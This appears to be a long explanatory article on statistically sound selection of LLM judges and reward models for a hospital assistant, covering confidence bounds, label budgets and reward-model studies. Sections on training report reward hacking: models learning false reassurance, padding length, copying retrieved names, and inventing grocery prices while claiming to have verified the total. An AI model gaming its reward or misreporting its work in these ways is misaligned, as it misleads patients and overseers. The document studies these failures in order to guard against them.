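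### Why the lowest score is usually too low

Suppose a judge is right 85% of the time on each of six dimensions, and the staff test it on 100 labels per dimension. Each score has a standard error of

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) = 0.036

By chance, some of the six scores will be above 0.85 and some below, and taking the minimum selects one of the low ones. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest of six scores is on average 1.27 standard errors below the true value. The judge's lowest score will therefore average about 0.80, even though its true value is 0.85 on every dimension. Quadrupling the labels halves this bias, so with 400 labels per dimension the lowest score averages about 0.83.

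The bias is largest for judges that are equally good at everything. If another judge is right 80% of the time on safety and 95% of the time on the other five dimensions, its lowest score will nearly always be its safety score, which will average 0.80. With 100 labels per dimension, both judges would have the same expected lowest score, even though the first judge is 5 points better on its worst dimension.

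Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found a similar problem in studies of whether a model works equally well for different groups of people. They simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups. The measured gap between the best and worst groups was too large on average, even when the model was equally accurate for all of them, and it grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, didn't fix this. When the model was equally accurate for 100 groups of 50 people each, the 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups missed the true value of zero in all 1,000 simulations.

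Their analysis also provides a quick check. On average,

observed variance between groups = true variance + average sampling variance

Suppose a judge scores 0.80, 0.83, 0.85, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.89 on six dimensions, with 100 human labels for each. The variance of these scores is 0.0010, while sampling error alone would produce about 0.0013. The scores are therefore no evidence that the judge is worse on the dimension where it scored 0.80 than on any other.

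### Why the winning candidate's score is often too high

Comparing many candidates creates the opposite bias. If each of ten candidates is right about safety 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the highest score on 100 labels will average about 90%. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even when every individual estimate is unbiased, because people tend to choose an option whose value they have overestimated. The effect is weaker when the options differ in true value. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this when they corrected the paper's simulation results.

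Choosing the candidate with the highest minimum score combines the two biases. With ten candidates, all right 85% of the time on each of the six dimensions, the winner's minimum score would average about 0.84, so the biases nearly cancel. With 4,480 such candidates, the number of combinations of model, prompt and settings that Salinas and colleagues searched, it would average about 0.88. Real candidates differ in quality and often make the same mistakes on the same answers, so the staff can't correct for the biases by subtracting a standard amount.

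The top scorer on a small sample may also be the wrong choice. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested eight prompts for sorting customer support tickets on a set of 120, then repeatedly drew samples of 20. In 43% of those samples, the prompt with the highest score was not the best overall.

The remedy is to test the winner on newly labeled answers. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a language model repeatedly proposed changes to a system and kept those that did well on a selection set. After 19 rounds, the improvement measured on that set exceeded the improvement on 300 held-out items by an average of 10.8 points with the smallest selection set and 1.8 points with the largest. A statistical correction removed most of the average bias. But with 16 selection items and the least cautious rule for accepting changes, the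 remaining bias ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points, depending on the setting.

The staff should finish choosing the model, prompt and settings before they use the confirmation labels. Arawjo warns that even reading a judge's disagreements with a set of labels and then adjusting the prompt makes those labels unsuitable for the final test.

*When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) considers one situation where reusing the labels is less dangerous, which is when someone later decides whether to replace the winner with an updated version of itself. The winner's inflated score makes the update look relatively worse, so comparing the two on the original labels doesn't increase the risk of a false upgrade. That test shows only whether the update is better than the winner, so the hospital would still need new labels to check the update against the pass marks.

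### Requiring evidence on every dimension

The staff also need a rule for the confirmation test. They could admit the winner if its lowest score is at least 0.80, but a judge that is excellent on five dimensions and has a true safety score just below 0.80 would pass nearly half the time.

Under a stricter rule, the staff admit the judge only if the 95% lower confidence bound on its accuracy is above the pass mark in all six dimensions. They calculate each bound so that it exceeds the judge's true accuracy at most 5% of the time.

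Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proved that when a judge must pass every test to be admitted, the individual tests don't need to be stricter to account for their number. People who run several tests usually make each one stricter because every additional test is another chance to be wrong. Suppose the judge's true accuracy on safety is below the pass mark. It will pass the safety test at most 5% of the time, and having to pass the other five tests can only lower its chance of being admitted. The risk of wrongly admitting it is therefore at most 5%, however many dimensions there are.

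Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The staff want to rule out a union of possibilities, namely that the judge is inadequate on safety, on accuracy, or on some other dimension. The results that lead to admission are an intersection, because the judge must pass every test.

The risk of wrongly accepting a judge approaches 5% only if the judge barely misses one pass mark and easily clears the rest. If its true accuracy is exactly at the pass mark on two dimensions and the errors are independent, it passes both tests 0.25% of the time.

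Berger's example was upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for qualities such as strength, shrinkage, colorfastness and flammability. Some standards applied to averages and others to proportions, so modeling them all together would have been difficult. Testing each one separately avoided that problem. The hospital would face the same problem if it used different measures for different dimensions.

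The guarantee covers only one judge. If the staff apply the rule to ten candidates that all barely miss one pass mark, the chance of admitting at least one can reach 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). They can bring the risk back to 5% by selecting one candidate first and confirming it on new labels. Retesting a judge also raises the risk, so if the staff plan to collect more labels after a narrow failure, they can use 97.5% bounds for both tests to keep the total risk at or below 5%.

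### Why good judges fail, and how many labels prevent it

The rule's weakness is that it rejects many good judges when labels are scarce. For accuracy, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval in small samples and advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. With a pass mark of 0.80 and n labels, the Wilson lower bound is above the mark if the judge's score is higher than

0.80 + 1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / n)

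With 100 labels, this is 0.866, so a judge must get 87 right. A judge with a true accuracy of 0.85 does that only about a third of the time, and it has to do it on all six dimensions:

| Labels per dimension | Score needed | Chance of passing one dimension | Chance of passing all six, independent errors | Chance of passing all six, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.866 | 33% | 0.1% | 5% |
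| 300 | 0.838 | 72% | 14% | 36% |
| 400 | 0.833 | 83% | 33% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 0.821 | 99.5% | 97% | 98% |

The fourth column is the third raised to the sixth power. With 400 labels, for example, it is 0.83⁶, or about 0.33. Even with 300 new answers for confirmation, as many as in its original set, the hospital would reject this judge 86% of the time.

The scores are often correlated because clinicians grade the same answers on every dimension. A judge that misreads an answer may get its accuracy, completeness and safety all wrong. Its errors then tend to fall on the same answers, which makes it more likely to pass every test than if the errors were independent. If the errors coincided completely, a judge that passed one test would pass them all, so the chances in the third column would also be the chances of passing all six. The 5% limit on false admissions holds for any correlation.

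The staff can estimate the number of labels they need per dimension from

n = [(z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the pass mark and p₁ is the accuracy they expect. z₁ is 1.645 for a 95% bound, and z₂ depends on the chance they want a good judge to have of passing each dimension. If errors are independent across dimensions, an 80% chance of passing all six requires a 96.3% chance on each, so z₂ is 1.79. With a pass mark of 0.80 and a true accuracy of 0.85, each dimension needs about 675 labels. Testing only one dimension would take about 370, so testing six nearly doubles the number per dimension. Correcting for six tests is unnecessary and would raise the 675 to about 1,020.

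The number of labels needed depends more on the margin than on the number of dimensions. If the judge's true accuracy is 0.90 instead of 0.85, about 145 labels per dimension are enough, rather than 675. Clinicians can label every dimension of the same answer, so 675 labels per dimension requires only 675 answers, but clinicians still have to make 4,050 separate judgments across the six dimensions.

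A more complicated test might admit more good judges with the same labels. *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities* (Liu and Berger, 1993) constructs one for normally distributed measurements with known variances and correlations. But Berger's earlier report cites a theorem that, under certain conditions, any test more powerful than the simple rule can fail a judge that would have passed if one of its scores had been lower. A hospital would have trouble defending such a test.

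### Spending more labels on doubtful dimensions

The staff can collect more labels for some dimensions than for others. Suppose a judge's true accuracy is 0.92 on four dimensions and 0.85 on two, and the hospital can afford 2,400 labels. With 400 labels per dimension, the judge is almost certain to pass the four strong dimensions but has only a 69% chance of passing both weaker ones. If the staff instead collect 150 labels for each strong dimension and 900 for each weaker one, the total is the same, but the judge's chance of admission rises to about 98%.

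The hospital won't know in advance which dimensions are doubtful, but it can get a rough idea from the labels it used to choose the candidate. The final test should still use only new labels. Clinicians would grade some of the new answers on every dimension and the rest only on the doubtful ones.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, makes a similar recommendation for studies that combine human and AI ratings to measure a system's quality. Kim's method assigns more human ratings to the kinds of material where the AI ratings predict them less accurately.

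Rare failures need a separate calculation. To show with 95% confidence that a judge misses fewer than 5% of unsafe answers, the staff need at least 59 unsafe answers, even if the judge catches every one (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). If 1% of the assistant's answers are unsafe, they would have to label about 5,900 randomly chosen answers to find 59. They will probably need to search for unsafe answers or create realistic ones instead.

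### Borrowing evidence from other dimensions

When labels are scarce, partial pooling can make the estimates more precise. It moves each score toward what the other scores would predict, and it moves uncertain scores further. In its simplest form, the estimate for a dimension is

γ × (its own score) + (1 − γ) × (the average score)

where γ = σ² / (σ² + d). Here σ² is the true variance between dimensions, and d is the sampling variance of this dimension's score. With many labels, d is small and the estimate stays close to the dimension's own score.

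*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is useful for small slices. Its dataset of 5,000 diabetes patients included 620 women over 80, but only six of those women were Hispanic. To estimate a model's performance for that group of six, the method also uses data from other patients who share their age group, gender or ethnicity. This was considerably more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for small groups. The hospital could similarly estimate a judge's accuracy on Spanish answers about drug doses partly from its results on other Spanish answers and on dose answers in other languages.

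However, pooling may not help much without additional information. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimated the accuracy of the model phi-4 on 34 types of task, using about 27 labels for each. When each type was estimated separately, the typical error was 8.2 percentage points, and moving the estimates toward a common average barely reduced it. The error fell to 5.9 points when the estimates took into account how often earlier models had answered each question correctly and how the tasks were grouped into benchmarks. Collecting nearly twice as many labels would have had about the same effect. A hospital that had tested earlier judges on the same questions could use those results similarly.

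Pooling is risky for the admission decision because it can hide a weak dimension. Suppose a judge scores 0.87 on five dimensions and 0.75 on safety, with 100 labels each. After subtracting sampling error, the estimated variance between dimensions is about 0.0011, and the sampling variance for safety is about 0.0019. That makes γ about 0.37, so the pooled estimate for safety is

0.37 × 0.75 + 0.63 × 0.85 = 0.81

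The judge's safety score has risen above the pass mark of 0.80 only because of its results on other dimensions. Clinical trial researchers who use these methods know about this problem. *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) reports separate results for patient groups whose response differs from the average, because the bias is expected to be larger for them.

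Pooled estimates also lack the guarantee that Berger proved for separate tests. The hospital can use them to decide which slices need more labels, but it should use each dimension's own labels to decide whether to admit an evaluator, at least for the safety dimension.

### Choosing which answers to label

The confidence bounds assume that clinicians label a random sample of the answers. If they mostly label answers that patients complained about, more labels won't correct the resulting bias. Kawano and colleagues showed this with users' ratings of chatbot replies. When they sampled rejected replies about twice as often as others and ignored this in the analysis, the estimates stayed biased as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

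A random sample can still be unrepresentative by chance, especially if it is small. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, try to avoid unlucky samples by using other models' grades:

1. The candidate judge and several other models grade all the answers.
2. The staff calculate how well the candidate agrees with the other models over the whole set.
3. A program draws 20 random subsets of the size that the clinicians can afford to label.
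4. It selects the subset on which the candidate's agreement with the other models is closest to the figure for the whole set.
5. Clinicians label that subset, and the staff calculate the candidate's agreement with them.

Unell and colleagues tested the method with five judges on 15 sets of human ratings, using between 5 and 50 labels. Compared with random sampling, it reduced the average error of the reliability estimate by 18.7% and needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same average error. In one medical example, it needed 25 labels to match the accuracy of 50 random ones. At five minutes per label and $500 an hour, that saved about $1,042.

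The advantage is less dependable in any single trial. Metric Match had the lower average error in 84% of comparisons, but its estimate was closer to the truth in only 54% of individual trials. It also helped less as the number of labels grew. With 50 labels, its estimate of Krippendorff's alpha was closer to the truth than the random sample's in only 46.5% of trials.

The method assumes that a subset that misrepresents the candidate's agreement with other models will also misrepresent its agreement with people. Unell and colleagues think this assumption failed where the method did worse than random sampling. It could fail on a dimension where models miss the same cases, as three judges in Owiredu-Ashley's test all missed the most serious escalations. If the models agree with one another about such cases, their grades can't show whether a subset contains too many or too few of them.

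Metric Match also gives an estimate without a confidence bound, and its subset isn't a simple random sample, so the staff can't use it directly in Berger's test. The best subset for judging safety may also differ from the best one for clarity, and then clinicians couldn't reuse the same answers for every dimension. The method seems most useful for eliminating poor candidates with few labels before the confirmation test, though Unell and colleagues didn't study choosing the best of several judges.

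### Using a model to replace some of the labels

A judge model's verdicts can also replace some human labels. In prediction-powered inference, the judge grades all of the assistant's answers and clinicians grade a random sample of them. The staff then subtract the judge's average error on the sample from its average score on all the answers. This removes the judge's bias, even if nobody knows what caused it.

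The savings depend on the squared correlation, ρ², between the judge's scores and the human ones. Arawjo gives the number of human labels that the combined data are worth as

effective labels = n / [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)]

where n is the number of human labels and N is the total number of answers. With 50 human labels, 1,000 answers and a ρ² of 0.4, the result is about 81. Arawjo's simulations found a similar gain of roughly half at that level, and little or no benefit when ρ² was below 0.2.

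Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that the gain is limited when the judge is no better at its task than the graded model is. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, and the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are. Then ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can save more than half of the human labels, however many answers the judge grades.

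Suppose an assistant gets 90 of 100 answers right, and two judges each grade 90 of the 100 correctly. The first judge catches all 10 wrong answers but also rejects 10 right ones. Its ρ² is 0.44, so it can save at most 44% of the labels. The second judge misses five wrong answers and rejects five right ones. Its ρ² is 0.20, so it can save at most 20%. Both judges have 90% raw agreement, but the first can save more than twice as many labels.

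In experiments with multiple-choice questions and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that even the best possible savings in human labels were usually below half. The exceptions involved strong models judging weaker ones. The limit is mathematical, so it doesn't depend on the models they tested, which are now old. But it doesn't apply if judging is much easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the graded model could in principle save up to three-quarters of the labels.

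This result is about measuring the assistant, but the same math applies to testing a judge. The candidate judge takes the place of the graded model, and a second model predicts which of its verdicts clinicians would agree with. If those predictions are correct no more often than the candidate's own verdicts, the second model could at best reduce the 675 labels per dimension to about 340.

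## When the weakest dimension predicts results better than the average

The confirmation test checks a judge on answers the hospital's assistant writes now. If the hospital then trains the assistant to raise the judge's scores, its answers will change, and the judge may get more of them wrong. This is the main argument for caring more about an evaluator's weakest dimension than about its average.

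### How training can magnify a weakness

Suppose a judge grades 95% of ordinary answers correctly but only 20% of answers that falsely reassure a patient, because it rewards a confident tone. If 2% of the assistant's answers contain false reassurance, the judge is right 93.5% of the time. Training makes these answers more common because they score well. Once they make up 60% of answers, the judge is right only half the time (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.50), although the judge hasn't changed. A judge's accuracy on its weakest type of answer is its overall accuracy under the least favorable mix of answers, and training can push the mix in that direction.

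The argument relies on five assumptions:

1. The evaluator rewards the flaw. If it merely overlooks the flaw and scores both kinds of answer the same, training has no direct reason to make the flaw more common.
2. The model sometimes produces the flaw, since training can only reinforce what the model tries.
3. The flaw is an easier way to raise the score than real improvement.
4. Training continues long enough for the flaw to spread. Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point, and they may notice the problem and stop.
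5. The flaw affects the result that people care about.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

The most direct test of whether an evaluator's weakest dimension predicts training results is an early study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored all the answers. For each prompt, the researchers paired each reward model's highest-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs, with the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one.

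For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting models without knowing which was which. Their 12,190 votes produced these ratings:

| Reward model used in training | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
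| None (untrained Llama) | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

Frick and colleagues had also tested the reward models on 16,038 earlier votes, divided into six categories: hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, coding, math and pairs of similar answers. They standardized the scores in each category to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a category that was hard for all the models wouldn't always have the lowest score. They then correlated the ratings with different quantiles of each reward model's six scores, from the minimum (0) to the maximum (1). Lower quantiles predicted the ratings better for nearly every measure of performance. For accuracy, the correlation was highest, at 0.80, for a low quantile.

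The experiment hardly tests the researchers' suggestion that a model in training can exploit any weakness in its reward model. Each reward model scored a fixed set of answers once, so a copy of Llama that learned a bad habit could not earn more reward by exaggerating it. The low scores may instead have mattered because they identified reward models that chose poor training pairs.

The sample is also small, at nine models. The ratings mostly separate four good reward models from four poor ones, and the order within each group is uncertain. The correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.96, and it is the highest of the correlations at several quantiles. All nine results come from one base model and one training method.

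### Recalculating the comparison

The paper contains enough data to compare the mean and the minimum directly. It also reports each reward model's accuracy on five benchmarks with verifiable answers, which cover general knowledge, math, science, coding and instruction following. The correlations below are new calculations from the published scores, not results that Frick and colleagues reported:

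| Scores used to predict the ratings | Mean | Lowest score | Lowest standardized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six categories of votes | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| The same six, plus votes for the shorter answer | 0.63 | −0.27 | 0.31 |
| Five correctness benchmarks | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Five correctness benchmarks, without InternLM2-7B | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Across the six categories of votes, the minimum correlates slightly more strongly with the ratings than the mean does, but the gap of 0.08 could be chance. The categories overlap, and reward models that do well in one usually do well in the others. Skywork-Gemma, for example, has the lowest score of the nine models in all six. The mean and the minimum therefore have a correlation of 0.98, which makes these categories a weak test of the difference between them.

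On the correctness benchmarks, where the reward models have more distinct strengths, the mean predicts the ratings much better than the weakest dimension does. InternLM2-7B accounts for much of this. It chose correct code over incorrect code only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing and the lowest score in the data, yet the model it trained came third.

The fifth assumption probably failed here. None of the training prompts came from the coding benchmark, and the final ratings depended on visitors' votes, not on whether code passed its tests. InternLM2-7B correctly predicted 63.5% of earlier votes on coding prompts, the third-best result of the nine. It was bad at recognizing correct code but relatively good at predicting which code people would prefer, which was the ability that mattered in this experiment.

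The minimum is again sensitive to what the list includes. The paper reports accuracy on votes in which people preferred the shorter answer, a slice that its quantile analysis left out. Nemotron-4-340B did best on this slice, at 62.7%, and InternLM2-7B did worst, at 45.8%, but the model trained with Nemotron came last in the ratings. Adding the slice makes the minimum's correlation with the ratings negative, while the mean's correlation falls only from 0.71 to 0.63. Voters' taste for long answers doesn't explain this, because the model trained with InternLM2-7B still came third after the researchers adjusted the ratings for length and formatting.

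These calculations have the same limits as the original ones, including the sample of nine. They show the minimum's advantage in only one set of closely related categories, and they don't support using the minimum to rank reward models in general.

### Results change with the outcome and the training setup

A later study suggests that even the ranking of reward models may not carry over to other outcomes. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) trained the same version of Llama with several reward models, four of which appear to be among the nine above. These are the trained models' scores on four benchmarks, where higher is better:

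| | Untrained | InternLM2-7B | InternLM2-20B | Skywork 8B | Skywork 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 42.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 39.8 | 39.2 |
| WildBench | −0.9 | 19.9 | 30.7 | 20.8 | 19.5 |
| AlignBench | 4.66 | 4.89 | 4.90 | 5.07 | 5.18 |
| FoFo | 37.0 | 30.6 | 34.8 | 32.4 | 32.2 |

InternLM2-7B did best of the four reward models on Arena-Hard, as it had in the votes, and was the only one to train a Llama that beat the untrained version. InternLM2-20B led by about 10 points on WildBench, although the model it trained had been near the bottom in the votes. All four made Llama worse on FoFo, a test of following format instructions. No single summary of a reward model's scores could have predicted the rankings in the votes and all three tests.

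*RewardBench 2* found that how well a reward model matches the model it trains can matter more than the reward model's benchmark score. The paper used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which the model is repeatedly scored on new answers it writes. This is closer to the situation in the argument about exploitation than DPO on a fixed set of answers. Before training, Tulu averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very weak reward models led to worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar models, which roughly matched the 60.3 average of a version trained with DPO.

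Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse. They came from a different line of models than Tulu, or their developers had trained them on different prompts. Even a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct was a poor match for Tulu, although Tulu and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model. Testing more dimensions wouldn't have revealed this problem, because it depends on the combination of the two models.

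### Equal accuracy, opposite results

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a good average can hide a damaging weakness. The researchers studied generative reward models, which write an explanation before choosing the better of two answers. Two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had accuracies within 0.6 points of each other on each of three benchmarks. The researchers then used each one to train Qwen3-8B. Reward rose steadily in both cases, but while the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

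The two reward models differed in how often their reasons for correct verdicts matched a reference explanation. Depending on the benchmark, the reasons didn't match for 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts, compared with 20% to 40% of Qwen3-14B's. In one example from the paper, a user has frozen during a presentation, and a reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but for its bullet points. Training on such verdicts could teach a model to write bullet points.

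Choosing by the lowest of the three benchmark scores wouldn't have helped, because the two reward models' lowest scores were nearly the same, at 65.2% and 65.1%. None of the benchmarks checked the models' reasons.

Lai and colleagues also correlated reward models' scores with the performance of the models they trained. Ordinary accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38, while the share of verdicts that were right for the right reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Much of this gap seems to come from the one collapse. A new calculation using the six other reward models with training results in the paper gives correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Both measures therefore predicted ordinary differences in quality fairly well, but accuracy did not predict the collapse. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and checked the reward models' reasons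 against them, so the stricter measure depends partly on one model's judgment.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar pattern in which the flaw is easier to see. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise rewards by making answers longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable and produced better results on Arena-Hard. Scores on the original RewardBench were a useful guide to a reward model's quality, but its vulnerability to this kind of exploitation affected the results more.

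The length of training can also reverse a comparison. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), researchers compared an off-the-shelf reward model with a version they had improved through further training. When both reward models reasoned before giving verdicts, the model trained with the improved version peaked at a rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of the model trained with the off-the-shelf version. Without reasoning, the model trained with the improved version stayed ahead throughout. A developer who stopped early would have preferred the improved version in both cases.

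In these studies, a specific weakness sometimes decided the result, which supports the mechanism behind the argument. But none of them compared the mean across dimensions with the minimum, and they don't show that the lowest score on a standard list of dimensions would have identified the weakness.

Studies of rewards with several parts come closer to testing this. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which researchers added a reward for using visual evidence. The extra reward made exploitation worse when a keyword check decided whether an answer had used the evidence, but it helped in a setting where the judge was a model that could see the images. In another study, a reward for mentioning retrieved facts taught a model to make one search, copy a name from the results and stop. In both cases, one badly measured part of the reward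 changed how the model behaved.

### How one wrong score distorts the others

Many developers now use group-relative training, in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and learns from how they compare. An answer's effect on training depends on its advantage:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

A positive advantage makes similar answers more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. A wrong score for one answer therefore also changes the advantages of the rest. In this invented group of four, the evaluator makes a single mistake, giving a false reassurance a perfect score:

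| Answer | Correct reward | Correct advantage | Evaluator's reward | Resulting advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reassurance | 0.2 | −1.60 | 1.0 | +1.60 |
| Good answer | 0.6 | +0.53 | 0.6 | −0.53 |
| Best answer | 0.7 | +1.07 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Average answer | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.07 |

The evaluator scored three of the four answers perfectly, but training on its scores will encourage false reassurance and discourage the good answer, and the best answer will have no effect.

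*AgentOmnia* (2026), a report by Huawei Cloud's post-training team, describes five checks designed to catch this:

1. Accuracy on basic and advanced grading criteria, calculated separately because basic criteria are more numerous and can hide failures on advanced ones.
2. Whether the evaluator ranks answers to the same prompt in the right order.
3. How often it gives an answer an advantage with the wrong sign.
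4. How far the sizes of the advantages are from the correct ones.
5. Whether it gives the same answer the same score when asked again.

For the first and third checks, the team combines two scores with a weighted harmonic mean, which lies between the ordinary mean and the lower of the two. If an evaluator correctly identifies 95% of the answers that deserve a negative advantage but only 40% of those that deserve a positive one, the ordinary mean is 0.68 and the harmonic mean with equal weights is 0.56.

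The team then combines the five results into a weighted score and also requires each one to exceed its own threshold. The same combination of pass marks and averaging suits the hospital's choice among judges. Zhang and colleagues highlight the ranking and advantage checks because these expose evaluators that look adequate on overall measures but push training in the wrong direction or with the wrong strength.

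The thresholds apply to properties of the scoring, not to qualities such as safety and clarity, so the hospital would need to run the checks on each dimension it cares about. Because *AgentOmnia* also changed its training data and methods, its overall gains can't show how much the thresholds contributed. The team still found exploitation during training. In one shopping task, a model invented prices for groceries that weren't listed and claimed to have verified the total.

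Developers can also make the reward itself more conservative. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which several reward models scored each answer and training used an unfavorable score from the group, which reduced exploitation. Another method scores a chain of reasoning by its weakest step instead of the sum of its steps, so a model can't make up for a bad step by adding highly rewarded ones. Both support using a minimum during training, but across evaluators or steps, not across the dimensions of a rubric.

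### Training: pass marks and a trial run

If the hospital plans to train its assistant on an evaluator's scores, it should require the evaluator to pass on every dimension that training could affect. The evidence doesn't justify choosing the candidate with the highest minimum score, because an irrelevant dimension can determine that minimum, as it did for InternLM2-7B. A score below chance on a relevant dimension deserves particular attention because it means the evaluator rewards the wrong answer more often than random guessing would.

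Even a candidate evaluator that passes every check needs a short trial run. Clinicians can grade samples of the assistant's answers at several points during training and compare their grades with the evaluator's scores. If the scores keep rising while the clinicians' grades level off or fall, the assistant has probably learned to exploit a weakness in the evaluator that the original test missed. The trial should use the same base model and training method as the real run, because the match between models mattered a lot in *RewardBench 2*.

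### Best-of-N: the average for small choices, more caution for large ones

The strongest evidence for using the average comes from best-of-N selection. In *RewardBench 2*, 113 reward models chose among 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks. Their average scores across *RewardBench 2*'s six domains had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. This shows that the average works well across a wide range of reward models, but not that it works better than the minimum, which the researchers didn't test.

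Ranking models by their lowest score alone would have been an odd alternative, because all 21 leading models that the paper lists score lowest on following precise instructions. The ranking would compare only that skill, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would rise from fifth place to second.

The more answers an evaluator chooses from, the more important it is to know whether it overlooks a flaw or favors it. Suppose 5% of answers have a certain flaw. If the evaluator is indifferent to the flaw, it will pick a flawed answer about 5% of the time, regardless of the number of answers. If it always prefers flawed answers, it will pick one 19% of the time when choosing from four answers and 56% of the time when choosing from 16 (1 − 0.95¹⁶).

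Frick and colleagues saw signs of this. When InternLM2-7B chose among answers by Claude 3 Haiku, its share of correct choices, averaged over the five correctness benchmarks, peaked at 56.5% but fell to 46.2% with 32 answers to choose from. Athene-RM-70B's share fell from 63.3% to 60.5%. The hospital should test a judge with the number of answers it will choose from in practice and look for flaws that become more common as that number grows. An average is useful here only if it measures how well the judge compares answers to the same question. Landesberg's study showed that an overall correlation may not measure this.

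### Ranking systems: the average

To find out which of several assistants is best overall, the hospital can combine thousands of verdicts, and random errors largely cancel out. Suppose clinicians would prefer one assistant's answers 60% of the time, but the judge reverses a quarter of their preferences at random. The judge will then pick that assistant 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 55% of the time. With 1,600 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so the assistant's lead is still clear.

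Three evaluators from Frick and colleagues' data show how different this task is from choosing training pairs. One of them is a simple rule that always prefers the longer answer. The ranking column gives each evaluator's correlation with people's ranking of 20 systems:

| Evaluator | Individual votes predicted correctly | Ranking of 20 systems | Rating of the model it trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
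| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| Always prefer the longer answer | 59.8% | 0.34 | not tested |

Skywork-Gemma was the least accurate evaluator on individual votes, but it ranked the systems slightly better than Athene did. The model trained with it still did poorly. Across the nine reward models, ranking ability had almost no correlation with training results.

The length rule predicted more votes correctly than Skywork-Gemma but ranked the systems badly, because its errors consistently favored systems that write long answers, and collecting more verdicts doesn't correct such a bias. The average is therefore the right criterion for ranking if the judge's errors don't favor particular systems and the hospital knows the mix of questions well enough to use a weighted mean. A serious weakness in a slice that makes up 1% of the questions will rarely change the order, though it may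 be a reason not to use the winning system for those questions.

### Gates and oversight: separate limits for each serious error

For gates, the earlier procedure of pass marks followed by averaging still applies, with a limit on false accepts for each kind of error that could hurt someone. The reason for this procedure is the harm that individual errors can do, so it applies whether or not the minimum predicts training results.

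The limits need to be stricter if the assistant can try again after a rejection. Suppose a judge misses 10% of unsafe answers, and the assistant can produce only unsafe answers to a certain question. If the judge's errors are independent, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one of ten attempts will get through. Retrying until an answer passes favors answers the judge gets wrong, so the hospital should cap the number of attempts and send the question to a clinician when the cap is reached.

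## What to do when no candidate passes

Suppose the hospital's best candidate meets the pass marks for accuracy, completeness and clarity but misses 15% of unsafe answers, three times the limit. The staff can rewrite the rubric, give safety to a different evaluator, combine several judges or send some answers to clinicians. If they need only overall figures, they can also correct those for the judge's known errors. Trying the cheapest remedies first makes sense, but each one works only for certain kinds of failure.

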